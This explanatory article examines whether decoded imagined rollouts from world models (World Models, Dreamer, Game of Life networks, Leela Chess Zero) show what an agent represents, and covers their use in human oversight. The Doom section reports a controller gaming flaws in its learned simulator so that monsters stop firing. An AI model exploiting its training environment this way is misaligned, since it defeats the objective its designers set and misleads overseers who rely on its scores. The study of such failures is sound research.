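# Whether imagined rollouts in learned world models reveal what an agent internally represents

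## What an imagined rollout is and how it is read

A world model is a neural network that learns from an agent's past experience to predict how the agent's surroundings will change, usually given the action the agent takes. The agent can use it to try out an action without taking it. The model predicts the next situation, then uses that prediction as the starting point for another, for as many steps as the designers choose. Researchers call this process imagination and the chain of predicted situations an imagined rollout. "Imagination" here means that the network has simulated something the agent's sensors never recorded, and doesn't imply that the network has experiences.

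Jürgen Schmidhuber described controllers with a predictive module of this sort in papers from 1990 onward, and *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the idea into modern deep learning. Since then, people have used imagined rollouts mostly to train agents and to plan. A rollout might also serve as evidence about the agent. If it could be turned into pictures or words, it might show what the agent expects the world to do and what it expects its own actions to cause. But much can go wrong between the world and the picture, and seeing where requires knowing the parts involved.

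### The parts of the agent

An agent's encoder is a network that compresses observations, such as camera images, into a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder reduced a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from 12,288 numbers to 32. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so many agents also keep a memory that carries information from earlier observations and actions.

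The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Where the future is uncertain it returns a probability distribution, and the computer draws one next state from it. Other networks attach numbers to latent states. A reward predictor estimates the score the environment will give at a step, and a value network estimates the sum of the rewards still to come,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

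where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Last comes the policy, which turns a latent state into an action.

Many world models also have a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an observation. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *World Models*, give two reasons for including one: its errors help train the encoder and the dynamics model, and its output lets people look at imagined futures. An agent can work without a decoder, as in MuZero, a game-playing system that predicts rewards and values but doesn't generate images.

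### From one prediction to a rollout

DreamerV3, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, makes the difference between perceiving and imagining easy to see, because both start from the same memory. Write x for an observation, a for an action and h for the memory. At time t:

memory: hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

encoded state: zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

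imagined state: ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

The sign ~ means "is sampled from". The encoded state and the imagined state differ only in that the encoded state also depends on the new observation, xₜ. Training penalizes the distance between q and p, so the dynamics model learns to predict the encoder's output.

To produce a rollout, the agent leaves the observations out for good. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the procedure, which goes like this:

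1. The encoder turns the latest real observation into an encoded state.
2. The policy picks an action from the current latent state.
3. The memory update and the dynamics model turn that state and action into an imagined next state.
4. The imagined state takes the place of the encoded one, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the rollout is long enough.

Oh's version also decodes a picture at every step but never uses it as input. Each prediction starts from the latent state predicted at the previous step, so an early error stays in the rollout and later errors add to it.

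The actions need not come from the policy. An engineer can feed in the actions from a recorded episode, to compare the rollout with what happened, or a sequence that nobody has tried. Planners try many untested sequences. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of planner, which proposes a batch of action sequences, rolls each one forward, and measures how far the last imagined state is from the encoded goal image. The planner then shifts its proposals towards the better candidates and repeats the process. The agent carries out only the opening actions of the chosen plan before it observes its surroundings again and replans.

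DreamerV3's policy learns from imagined rollouts during training, but in the environment it picks each action directly from the current latent state, without searching through rollouts first. So two agents with nearly the same world model can differ in whether a rollout made at the moment of decision affects that decision.

### Four kinds of readout

A latent state is a list of unlabeled numbers, so a person can't interpret it just by looking at it. A readout is any method that turns it into something a person can interpret. Researchers use four main kinds, and each can add content that didn't come from the latent state.

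The oldest method is a decoder trained together with the world model. Hafner and colleagues reconstruct the agent's inputs "to shape the representations". The decoder's errors flow back into the encoder during training, so the encoder learns to keep whatever the decoder needs to redraw the image. The resulting pictures fit the latent states well, but they can't show what the agent would have represented if it had been trained without reconstruction. Critics and defenders of this method agree that the decoder changes what the latent state holds, but they disagree about whether the extra content is useful. Hegde and colleagues object that reconstruction forces the latent state to hold every visual detail a decoder might draw, relevant or not, while *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) argues that the retained detail helps when a policy learns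 from rollouts.

A post-hoc decoder avoids that problem. Researchers first freeze the world model, then train a decoder on its latent states, so nothing the decoder learns can reach the model. *DINO-WM* (2024) keeps decoder and dynamics model entirely separate in training, so that the decoder cannot affect planning. But a post-hoc decoder has seen many images, and it falls back on them. *DINO-WM* and *H-JEPA* (2026) both train their decoders to minimise the squared difference between the drawn image and the real one. For that penalty, the best possible picture D(z) for a latent state z is the average of all the training images x that share that latent state:

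D(z) = E[x | z]

Where information is missing, the rollout therefore shows the typical value, or a blur if the possible values differ a lot, rather than a visible gap.

A decoder may also invent content when given latent states unlike those it was trained on. *Valdi* (2026) guards against this by training each decoder on data gathered with the same model whose states it will decode, which should make the decoded futures more trustworthy. But those training states are encoded from real observations, and a long imagined rollout can drift to states that no real observation would produce and that the decoder was not trained on.

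One way to catch false detail is to generate many images from the same vector. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built a decoder that samples at random from the images that fit a representation. They argue that the representation contains the features that stay the same across samples and lacks those that vary. Variation seems to be the safer evidence, because a feature that nearly every training image had will appear in nearly every sample, whether or not the representation contains it.

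A probe is a small model that learns to predict one known quantity, such as a ball's position, from the latent state. It doesn't reconstruct the scene, so it can't invent details, but the researcher has to choose the quantity in advance and learns nothing about the others. A flexible probe may also compute something the agent never does, such as a speed from two stored positions. And a probe returns a number even when the latent state contains no trace of the quantity, because it learns to guess the average. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore test their probes on episodes kept out of training and compare the error with that of a control whose correct answers they have shuffled.

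The remaining kind is a network that translates latent states into sentences. A sentence can summarize a whole stretch of imagined time, which a single frame cannot. But a language model may add a motive or an ordinary detail that the latent states don't contain, because sentences of that sort usually include one. A world model that works in words avoids distortion from translation. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a large language model predicts the next state and the reward as plain text, so the text is the imagined state.

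### Comparing the prediction with the encoded state

A readout shows what a rollout contains, at best. Whether the rollout is right is a separate matter, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider put the basic comparison into one equation. Let s be the true state of the environment and f the true rule by which an action a changes it. Let r stand for the camera and the encoder together, so that r(s) is the encoded state, and let f̂ be the dynamics model. Then for every state and action

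f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

On the left, the agent encodes the situation and the model predicts the effect of the action. On the right, the agent takes the action, observes the result and encodes it. If both routes always end at the same vector, imagined rollouts follow the world. The comparison doesn't require access to the true state, since the encoder can process the next real observation, but the model must receive the actions the agent really took. To score whole rollouts, the same researchers use latent rollout consistency (LRC), the share of variance in the encoded state at a given step that the imagined state for that step explains.

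The equation has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every situation to the same vector. The next vector is then easy to predict and the two sides always match, but the vector carries no information about the situation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider rule this out by requiring different true states to have different latent states. Not every designer wants that requirement, since a value-equivalent model, which predicts rewards and values correctly, can merge situations that look quite different. Even a good encoder usually drops some information, and the equation can only test predictions about what the encoder keeps. The equation also assumes a deterministic environment. If chance plays a part, a single rollout from a perfect model may differ from what actually happens, so the fair comparison is between the distributions of predicted and actual outcomes.

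People can make the same comparison by eye. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) show three rows of images: the actual frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded imagined states. The re-encoded and imagined frames both come from the same decoder, so a difference between them points to the dynamics model, unless the imagined vectors are so unusual that the decoder fails on them. A difference between the actual and re-encoded frames can come from either the decoder or the encoder, which may have already dropped the detail, so Bansal and colleagues go too far in blaming only the decoder. They are more careful about blur, and judge that one of their two decoders locates objects well enough but that its blur is no evidence about the world model.

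### An invented example: the cart

This invented example separates three questions that are easy to confuse when a picture looks convincing. A cart stands at position 0 on a track, in front of a grey wall. Each push moves it by 1.0. The latent state stores the cart's exact position but no colour.

After five pushes the cart is at 5, but the dynamics model adds only 0.9 per push, so the fifth imagined state has the cart at 4.5. This is an error in accuracy, which is how well an imagined rollout matches what really happens under the same actions. The error already shows in the equation at the first push, where the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 1.0. After k pushes the gap is 0.1 × k.

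The decoder draws the wall brown because most walls in its training images were brown. This is an error of readout fidelity, which is how well the picture, number or sentence reports what the latent state contains. The latent state contains no colour, so the brown comes from the decoder's training images and is not evidence that the agent expects a brown wall. Even if the wall on the real track were brown, the picture would be correct only by luck. In a three-row comparison, the actual frame would show the cart at 5 in front of a grey wall, the re-encoded frame would show it at 5 in front of a brown wall, and the imagined frame would show it at 4.5 in front of a brown wall.

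The policy pushes whenever the current position is below 5 and otherwise does nothing. It never uses the rollout. This answers the question of use, which is whether the agent's choice of action depends on the imagined content. Inspecting the rollout alone could not answer it. Changing the imagined 4.5 to 7 or −2 tests it directly, and the cart's next action stays the same.

Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other two, and one fault can hide another. Suppose that most training images showed the cart parked at 5, and that the decoder has learned to draw it there whenever the latent state is close to 5. Given 4.5, the decoder draws the cart at 5. The cart's position in the picture now matches the real frame, even though the rollout is as wrong as before.

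An inaccurate rollout, however, can be very informative. Suppose a planner whose goal is position 4.5 replaces the policy, and the decoder correctly draws the model's predicted positions. In the model, each push moves the cart by 0.9, so the planner chooses five pushes, and the real cart overshoots to 5. The rollout gets the cart's final position wrong, but it explains why the planner chose five pushes, which an accurate rollout could not have done. Readout fidelity and use therefore matter more than accuracy for finding out what an agent internally represents.

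### Why an overseer would want to look first

Someone who sees only an agent's actions learns of a mistake when the agent makes it, which may be too late with a car or a robot arm. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that uses its world model to generate a plan before acting and asks a person to review it. The person can reject or revise the plan, or correct the world model itself with a description in words. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot that the floor is slippery, and every policy the robot then derives from its world model can take this into account.

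Knowing what an agent expected also lets engineers distinguish failures that look identical from outside. For example, a robot might knock over a glass. If its rollout showed the glass still standing, the robot mispredicted the effect of its own arm, and the engineers should work on the dynamics model. If the rollout showed the glass falling and the planner chose that plan anyway, the prediction was fine and the problem is in what the agent's rewards or goals penalize. The engineers could not distinguish these cases from a value estimate alone.

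Each of the cart's faults would undermine such a review. If a person were on the track at 4.8, the overseer would see the imagined cart stop at 4.5 and approve the plan, and the real cart would hit the person. The brown wall does less harm here, but a decoder that fills in typical scenery might also show an empty track. And because the policy ignores the rollout, editing the imagined plan would not change what the cart does. The rollout's actions still come from the agent's own policy, so it forecasts the agent's behaviour about as well as an outside engineer's simulation with the same errors would, but it does not explain that behaviour.

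## Game of Life and chess networks: reading steps the network was never asked to show

The decoders described so far read networks built to predict one step at a time. A network that only has to give a final answer might still compute it step by step, and its latent states would then contain an imagined rollout that nobody trained it to produce. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for such rollouts and found them in small networks that predict Conway's Game of Life, but not in a larger chess network. They hoped eventually to read the futures an agent considers when it makes a decision, such as where a left turn in a maze would lead.

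### Predicting the last board and decoding the ones before it

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours among the surrounding eight keeps its state, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) suggested Life as an idealized problem for studying networks that must work through hidden steps. Life also makes a readout easy to check, because a few lines of code can compute the true board at every step.

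The network encodes the first board as a latent state, updates that state several times with a block of convolutional layers (which apply the same small calculation at every position on the board), and decodes the last state into a board. Training penalized the difference between this board and the true final one. During training, each intermediate state served only as input to the next update. Afterwards, Wichers and colleagues also decoded the intermediate states to see whether this would produce the intermediate boards.

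The logit lens is a similar method for language models. The last stage of a language model turns a vector into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that stage to the vector from an earlier layer, which gives the word the model would predict if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. An output stage fitted to the last layer can then misread a middle layer that contains the right information.

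Two optional design choices in the Life experiment work against this drift. The first is to use the same weights for every update, so that one calculation has to handle both early and late latent states. The second is to add an autoencoder loss, which trains the encoder and decoder together to reproduce the first board without any updates in between. The decoder can then read the first and last latent states, and the researchers hoped the states between them would use the same format.

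### Scoring the pictures

Call the true boards s₁ to sₘ and the pictures decoded from the intermediate latent states h₁ to hₙ. After rounding every pixel to alive or dead, Wichers and colleagues compute

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(hᵢ, sⱼ) / min(n, m − 2)

where j skips the first and last boards, because the network trains on those. The function f is 0 if fewer than 95% of the pixels agree. Otherwise it is 1, or 0.5 if another picture has already matched the same board.

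With three steps there are two intermediate pictures and two intermediate boards, so the denominator is 2. In one of the paper's examples, one picture matches nothing and the other matches its board, which gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In another, both pictures match the same board, which gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The second network scores higher even though each network's pictures match only one of the two boards. The score also ignores order, because there is no obvious way to pair pictures with boards when the number of network updates differs from the number of Life steps.

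The 95% threshold is strict enough to rule out lucky guesses. If each cell starts alive with probability one half, about 27% of cells are alive one step later, so an empty picture would match about 73% of the pixels. An unrelated board with the same share of live cells would match about 60%.

| Life steps | Network updates | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Networks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
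| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | no | yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no | 20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | 16 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | yes | 22 | 0.74 |

The best setups come close to a perfect score. The score of 0.73 is weaker than it looks because a network with a spare update can score up to 1.5 by showing the single intermediate board twice.

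Wichers and colleagues also trained 15 three-step networks and recorded when each decoded board first reached 98% agreement with its true counterpart. On average, the second board reached that level 5,533 training steps before the final board, and the third reached it 2,773 steps before the final board. They infer that the network learns the intermediate boards first because it needs them for the last. The order fits that explanation, since a network that repeatedly applies one gradually improving rule will get the early boards right first, as small errors in the rule grow with each repetition. This comparison also matches each decoded board to the true board for the same step, which the order-blind score does not do.

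### How much the decoder supplies

The 0.99 is an average over favourable cases, because Wichers and colleagues counted only networks that had reached 99% training accuracy on the final board. That filter is reasonable, since a network that can't solve the task has no correct intermediate boards to find, but the networks that scored 0.56 and 0.40 met the same threshold. So networks that are equally good at the task can differ greatly in how well a decoder reads them. We can't tell from the scores whether the less readable networks represented the intermediate boards in another format or reached the final board without computing them, because the metric compares the decoded picture directly with the actual board.

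The choices that raised the score also push a network towards decodable states. With shared weights and the autoencoder loss, about the simplest solution is to apply the Life rule once per update, in the format the decoder already reads. The experiment shows that a network can learn to simulate step by step without training on the steps. It is much weaker evidence that a network built for other purposes would do so in a form a decoder could read.

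The researchers also tried two decoders on each network, an ordinary one and an adversarial one, and reported the better score. They trained the adversarial decoder to produce realistic boards by pitting it against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real Life boards from decoded ones. With two Life steps and three updates, the ordinary decoder averaged 0.58 and the adversarial one 0.65, but taking the better of the two for each network gives the 0.73 in the table. Nobody could make that selection on a network whose intermediate states are unknown, and the method is meant for such networks.

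The adversarial decoder may supply part of the answer itself. It raised the average from 0.15 to 0.71 when two updates had to cover three Life steps, and from 0.11 to 0.40 without shared weights. Without the autoencoder loss, it made no real difference (0.44 against 0.43). The encoder and the updates stayed frozen, so the latent states did not change and the whole gain came from the decoder.

The decoder can't have simply invented a realistic board, since an invented board would almost never match 95% of the true board's pixels. The information must have been in the latent state. But Life is deterministic, so the first board determines all the others, and a decoder given a latent state that kept only the first board could in principle calculate the second. The calculation is small. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) fits a full Life step into a two-layer convolutional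 network with 23 trainable parameters.

Encoders and decoders with a single layer scored 0.14 higher than those with three, which eases the worry that the decoder works out the steps itself. A single layer followed by a cutoff can't compute a Life step from a plain picture of the board. A dead cell comes alive with three live neighbours but stays dead with two or four, and a weighted sum with one cutoff can't pick out a middle value. The decoder could still finish a calculation that the network had half completed, for instance by turning neighbour counts stored in the latent state into live cells. Training the same decoder on a network with random weights would have shown how much the decoder can work out alone, but the paper reports no such control.

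The forum post *Visualizing neural network planning* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024), published a day before the paper, describes a variant that is harder in one respect. The network had to output only the number of live cells after the last step, so it never needed to draw a board. A separate decoder, trained to redraw the first board, was then applied to the intermediate states. The decoded boards had mean correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones. Without adversarial training, many cells came out somewhere between alive and dead, so in this variant the adversarial training helped at least partly by making cells more clearly one or the other.

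### The chess network that gave no clear boards

The paper mentions chess in one sentence, which says the idea "didn't end up working out" on a larger network. According to the forum post, the researchers took a trained AlphaZero-type network, which outputs a move and an estimate of who will win, and left its weights unchanged. They trained a decoder to draw the current board from the first layer, and the board after the chosen move from the last shared layer. Then they applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see positions the network was considering.

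In the chess network, Wichers and colleagues mostly saw the current position with pieces added or missing at random. In one picture, a rook vanished and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not consistently, and adversarial training didn't noticeably help. They acknowledged that the network might not search at all, but leaned towards thinking that their technique had missed the search. They suggested that a chess network may plan in terms such as attacking the kingside, without representing where every piece would stand.

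### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A month later, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported signs of look-ahead in a different chess network, without decoding any boards. The team studied Leela Chess Zero, whose full engine searches through many continuations. They switched the search off and examined a single pass through the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. This network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares' vectors hold a given piece of information.

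The test positions were puzzles with one winning line. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information stored at h4 should affect how much weight it gives the knight move.

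Jenner and colleagues tested this by changing the position slightly so that the best move was different. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the vector for one square at one layer into a run on the original. At layer 10, replacing the vector at the third move's landing square cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero cut the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

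The random copy provides the control that the Life experiment lacked, and the interventions show that the network uses the information. But this is not an imagined rollout of whole boards, since intervening on the opponent's reply, without which the third move makes no sense, had no comparable effect. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. Probes could detect the opponent's moves, but intervening on them still had little effect. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. Cruz concedes that the tests can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

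Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network down into features that respond to recognizable facts, such as which squares a bishop can reach or an enemy rook defends. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. Copying the feature for "defended by a rook" onto h7 cut the probability of that move from 28.75% to 9.32%. On average, the two leading moves shared only about 7% of their most influential features. If that is typical, the network may never assemble the single board that a decoder draws for each layer, because it handles several candidate moves in parallel through facts about particular squares.

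The logit lens gives readable results on Leela when the output is a move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final stage to every layer of the model that Jenner and colleagues had studied, and had the resulting players compete. The layer 10 player was rated 1,082, against 2,268 for the complete network. Yet interventions on the third move's square have a large effect at layer 10. The lens misses the information there because the final stage scores each move from the vectors at its own start and landing squares, and the attention head that brings in the third move acts only at layer 12.

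Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer picked the winning move and the final output did not. A probe could still identify the third move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the look-ahead connection still lowered the winning move's probability. When the researchers steered the network away from its late bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So an imagined move can influence the network's preferences but be outweighed by other factors, which means the network can use it to a greater or lesser degree.

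### When a decoder finds nothing

A failed decoding is evidence against the narrow hypothesis that the latent states contain whole future situations in a format this decoder can decode. For the AlphaZero-type network, that evidence is modest but real, because the decoder still produced something close to the current position at intermediate layers, so it had not failed completely. Whether that network looked ahead is still open. The Leela results can't settle this because Leela has a different architecture, but they show that look-ahead can be represented as landing squares and relations between pieces, which a board decoder isn't built to output. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and represents its plans as moves.

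A decoder's failure to find future boards would be stronger evidence that they are absent if the same decoder had first found them in a comparable network known to contain them. The Life networks provide this test only for small networks trained to be legible. Without such a test, an overseer who decodes an agent's latent states and finds no plan should not conclude that the agent has none.

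## World Models and Dreamer: agents that train on their own predictions

An agent built around a world model is known to use rollouts, whereas this was unclear for the chess networks. Its designers deliberately run the model forward and train the policy on the result. If the policy later fails in the real environment, the rollouts it trained on may explain why. In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to survive in a simulated video game by exploiting mistakes in the simulation.

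### Learning Doom inside a model of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three parts. An image compressor turns each frame into a short vector, z. A recurrent network, which carries a memory, h, from step to step, predicts the next z from the current z and the action. A controller, their name for the policy, computes the action from z and h with a single weighted sum. In the Doom experiment, the compressor and recurrent network together had about 6.1 million parameters and the controller had 1,088, so nearly everything the agent learned about the game was in the world model.

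In an earlier car-racing test, giving the controller h as well as z raised the average score from 632 to 906. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that h contains information about what will happen next, so the controller can take sharp corners without running the model forward. But h also records how the car has been moving, which a single frame can't show, so some of the gain may come from memory rather than prediction.

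In the Doom task, monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room and the player dodges them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the compressor and the predictor on them. The predictor also learned to estimate whether the player would die at the next step, so it could fully replace the game, and the controller then trained inside it without any real frames.

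The predictor learned from random play to move the player left when the action was "left", stop the player at the walls and keep several fireballs on separate paths, though it didn't reliably reproduce the number of monsters. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode as a case of an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

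The controller could find these tricks easily for two reasons. It reads h, the simulator's internal state, so it can learn which movements push that state in a favourable direction. The predictor had also trained only on random play, so a controller that does not move at random soon reaches situations unlike those in the recordings, where predictions are less reliable. Training then rewards whichever errors prolong survival. A world model's error rate on recorded games can therefore be much lower than its error rate in a trained policy's rollouts.

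### Imagined and real scores

The predictor returns a mixture of several bell curves, which can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding still. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw from this mixture is. At a low temperature, the draw nearly always follows the most likely possibility, and unlikely ones come up more often as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each controller in the real game.

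| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of τ = 0.10, the controller survives almost to the time limit inside the model, but in the real game it does no better than random play. The simulated monsters never fire at this temperature, whatever the player does, because sampling never selects the part of the mixture in which fireballs form. At τ = 1.15, the model is harder than the game. Fireballs move less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, and a controller that copes with this does well in real Doom. Imagined scores are highest where real scores are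 lowest, so using imagined scores alone to choose the temperature would have led to the wrong choice.

The monsters never shoot in decoded rollouts at τ = 0.10, so anyone who had watched the rollouts would have seen the problem before the controller played the real game. Although the images misrepresent Doom, they accurately show the environment the controller trained in, which explains why it never learned to dodge. The survival scores provide a check on the decoder because the predictor estimates death from its own state, without using the images. Near-perfect survival therefore confirms that the deadly fireballs are missing from the simulation itself, not just from the images.

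The predictor had still learned that monsters fire, since the same network produces fireballs at higher temperatures. A rollout is one sample from the model's prediction at one temperature, and τ = 0.10 hides most of what the model learned. An engineer who wants to know what the model predicts should draw many rollouts at temperature 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Checking what the controller learned from requires rollouts at the temperature used to train the controller.

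### How Dreamer learns to predict

The Dreamer agents, including DreamerV3, build on a model from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). That paper's agent, PlaNet, chose actions by searching through imagined rollouts. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's model but replaced the search with a policy trained on imagined rollouts.

PlaNet's recurrent state-space model splits the latent state into a deterministic part h and a random part z. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that h carries memory and z captures uncertainty. If the whole state were random, the sampling at every step would gradually corrupt older information. A fully deterministic state would force the model to predict one future even where several are possible.

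Dreamer draws encoded states from the posterior q(z | h, x) and imagined states from the prior p(z | h). At each step of a recorded sequence, the model computes both distributions and draws z from the posterior. Other networks then use h and z to predict the image x, the reward r and a flag c for whether the episode continues.

In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues add up three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

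L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred penalizes errors in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward and the flag. KL measures how much one distribution differs from another, and sg means that training treats the term in brackets as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which teaches the model to predict. L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, so the encoder learns to produce states that are easier to predict.

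If L_rep were too strong, it would push the encoder towards the trivial solution of using the same state for every situation. Its small weight of 0.1 and the threshold of 1 prevent this. Suppose a monster is equally likely to shoot a fireball or not, and everything else about the next frame is certain. The posterior puts probability 1 on what happened and the prior puts 1/2 on it, so the KL is ln(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.69. This is below the threshold, so neither loss pushes the encoder to leave the fireball out of the state.

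L_rep also affects any test that compares imagined states with encoded ones, because the test uses the encoded states as its standard, and training has already adjusted the encoder to suit the predictor. If a detail is hard to predict and has little effect on the reconstruction, the encoder and predictor may both leave it out. The imagined states will then match the encoded ones better than they match the world.

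### Learning a policy without pictures

DreamerV3 trains its policy on short rollouts of about 15 steps, each starting from an encoded state in the agent's recorded experience. Working backwards from the last step, where R is simply the value estimate, the agent combines the predicted rewards and values into a return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here v is the value network's estimate, γ is 0.997, and λ = 0.95 sets how much weight the imagined rewards get compared with v. The policy learns to favour actions whose return was higher than v and to avoid those whose return was lower. *Dream to Control* trained the policy more directly: because every part of the model is a differentiable network, the computer can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted value, and adjust the policy accordingly.

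The policy never receives a decoded image, so deleting the decoder from a trained agent would not change its actions. A decoded frame may therefore blur or omit details in h or z that the policy responds to, and it may sharply show objects that don't affect the policy. The same caution applies to interpreting a network's verbal descriptions of Dreamer's imagined plans.

### Predicted and real video

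*Dream to Control* compares the model's predictions with real video in two recorded sequences kept out of training. The model encodes the first 5 frames and predicts the next 45 from the recorded actions alone, and the decoder turns those predictions into images. The paper calls its long-term predictions accurate, and 45 steps is about three times as long as the rollouts that train the policy. The DreamerV3 paper repeats the comparison with a 3D maze, a four-legged robot and Minecraft.

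These comparisons are encouraging but weak evidence, because they are a few illustrated sequences without an error score, and readers can't tell how typical they are. In the maze, a mismatch may also reflect missing information rather than a fault in the model, since five frames don't show what is around the next corner. Measurements that compare DreamerV3's latent rollouts with a simulator are more informative.

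Replaying recorded actions also doesn't test for the kind of failure seen in Doom, where the errors appeared once a policy had trained to exploit them. DreamerV3 has some protection against this because it keeps acting in the real environment while it trains. If the policy learns a trick that works only in the model, it will try the trick in the real environment, and the model will then train on the recorded failure. Ha and Schmidhuber had recommended a similar loop for harder tasks. The loop makes lasting exploits less likely, but the model is corrected only after the agent has made the mistake in the real environment.

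### How much the latent states depend on redrawing images

*Dream to Control*, one of the Dreamer papers, tested how much the agent depends on reconstruction by comparing three training signals for its latent states. Reconstructing the image worked best on most tasks. With a contrastive signal, which rewards states that can be matched to their own images, the agent solved about half of the tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough.

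The later papers kept all the training signals but stopped some of them from affecting the latent states. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, blocking the image signal lowered performance on 51 games, raised it on 3 and made no difference on 1. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the image signal or the reward and value signals on 14 tasks, and found that performance depended mostly on image reconstruction.

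These experiments measure scores, so they are only indirect evidence about what the latent states contain. They do suggest that Dreamer's latent states hold much more information than the rewards alone would require, and the decoder can render this extra information. That makes the decoded images a poor guide to what matters to the agent, because they show scenery that affects no decision alongside the things the policy responds to.

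Some newer variants don't use reconstruction. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes it from DreamerV3, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) instead trains the model to predict a continuous, deterministic representation. Viewing these agents' rollouts requires a post-hoc decoder.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaced the recurrent model with a much larger transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game. It couldn't test its predictions there and correct the mistaken ones, so the danger that Ha and Schmidhuber had found in Doom arose again.

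Training has three phases:

1. An image compressor called a tokenizer learns to encode and redraw frames, and the researchers then freeze it. A dynamics model learns to predict the tokenizer's vectors from earlier vectors and actions. It starts each new frame from random noise and cleans it up in four passes.
2. The dynamics model gains extra inputs that state the current task, and extra outputs that predict the players' actions and the rewards.
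3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, while the dynamics model stays fixed.

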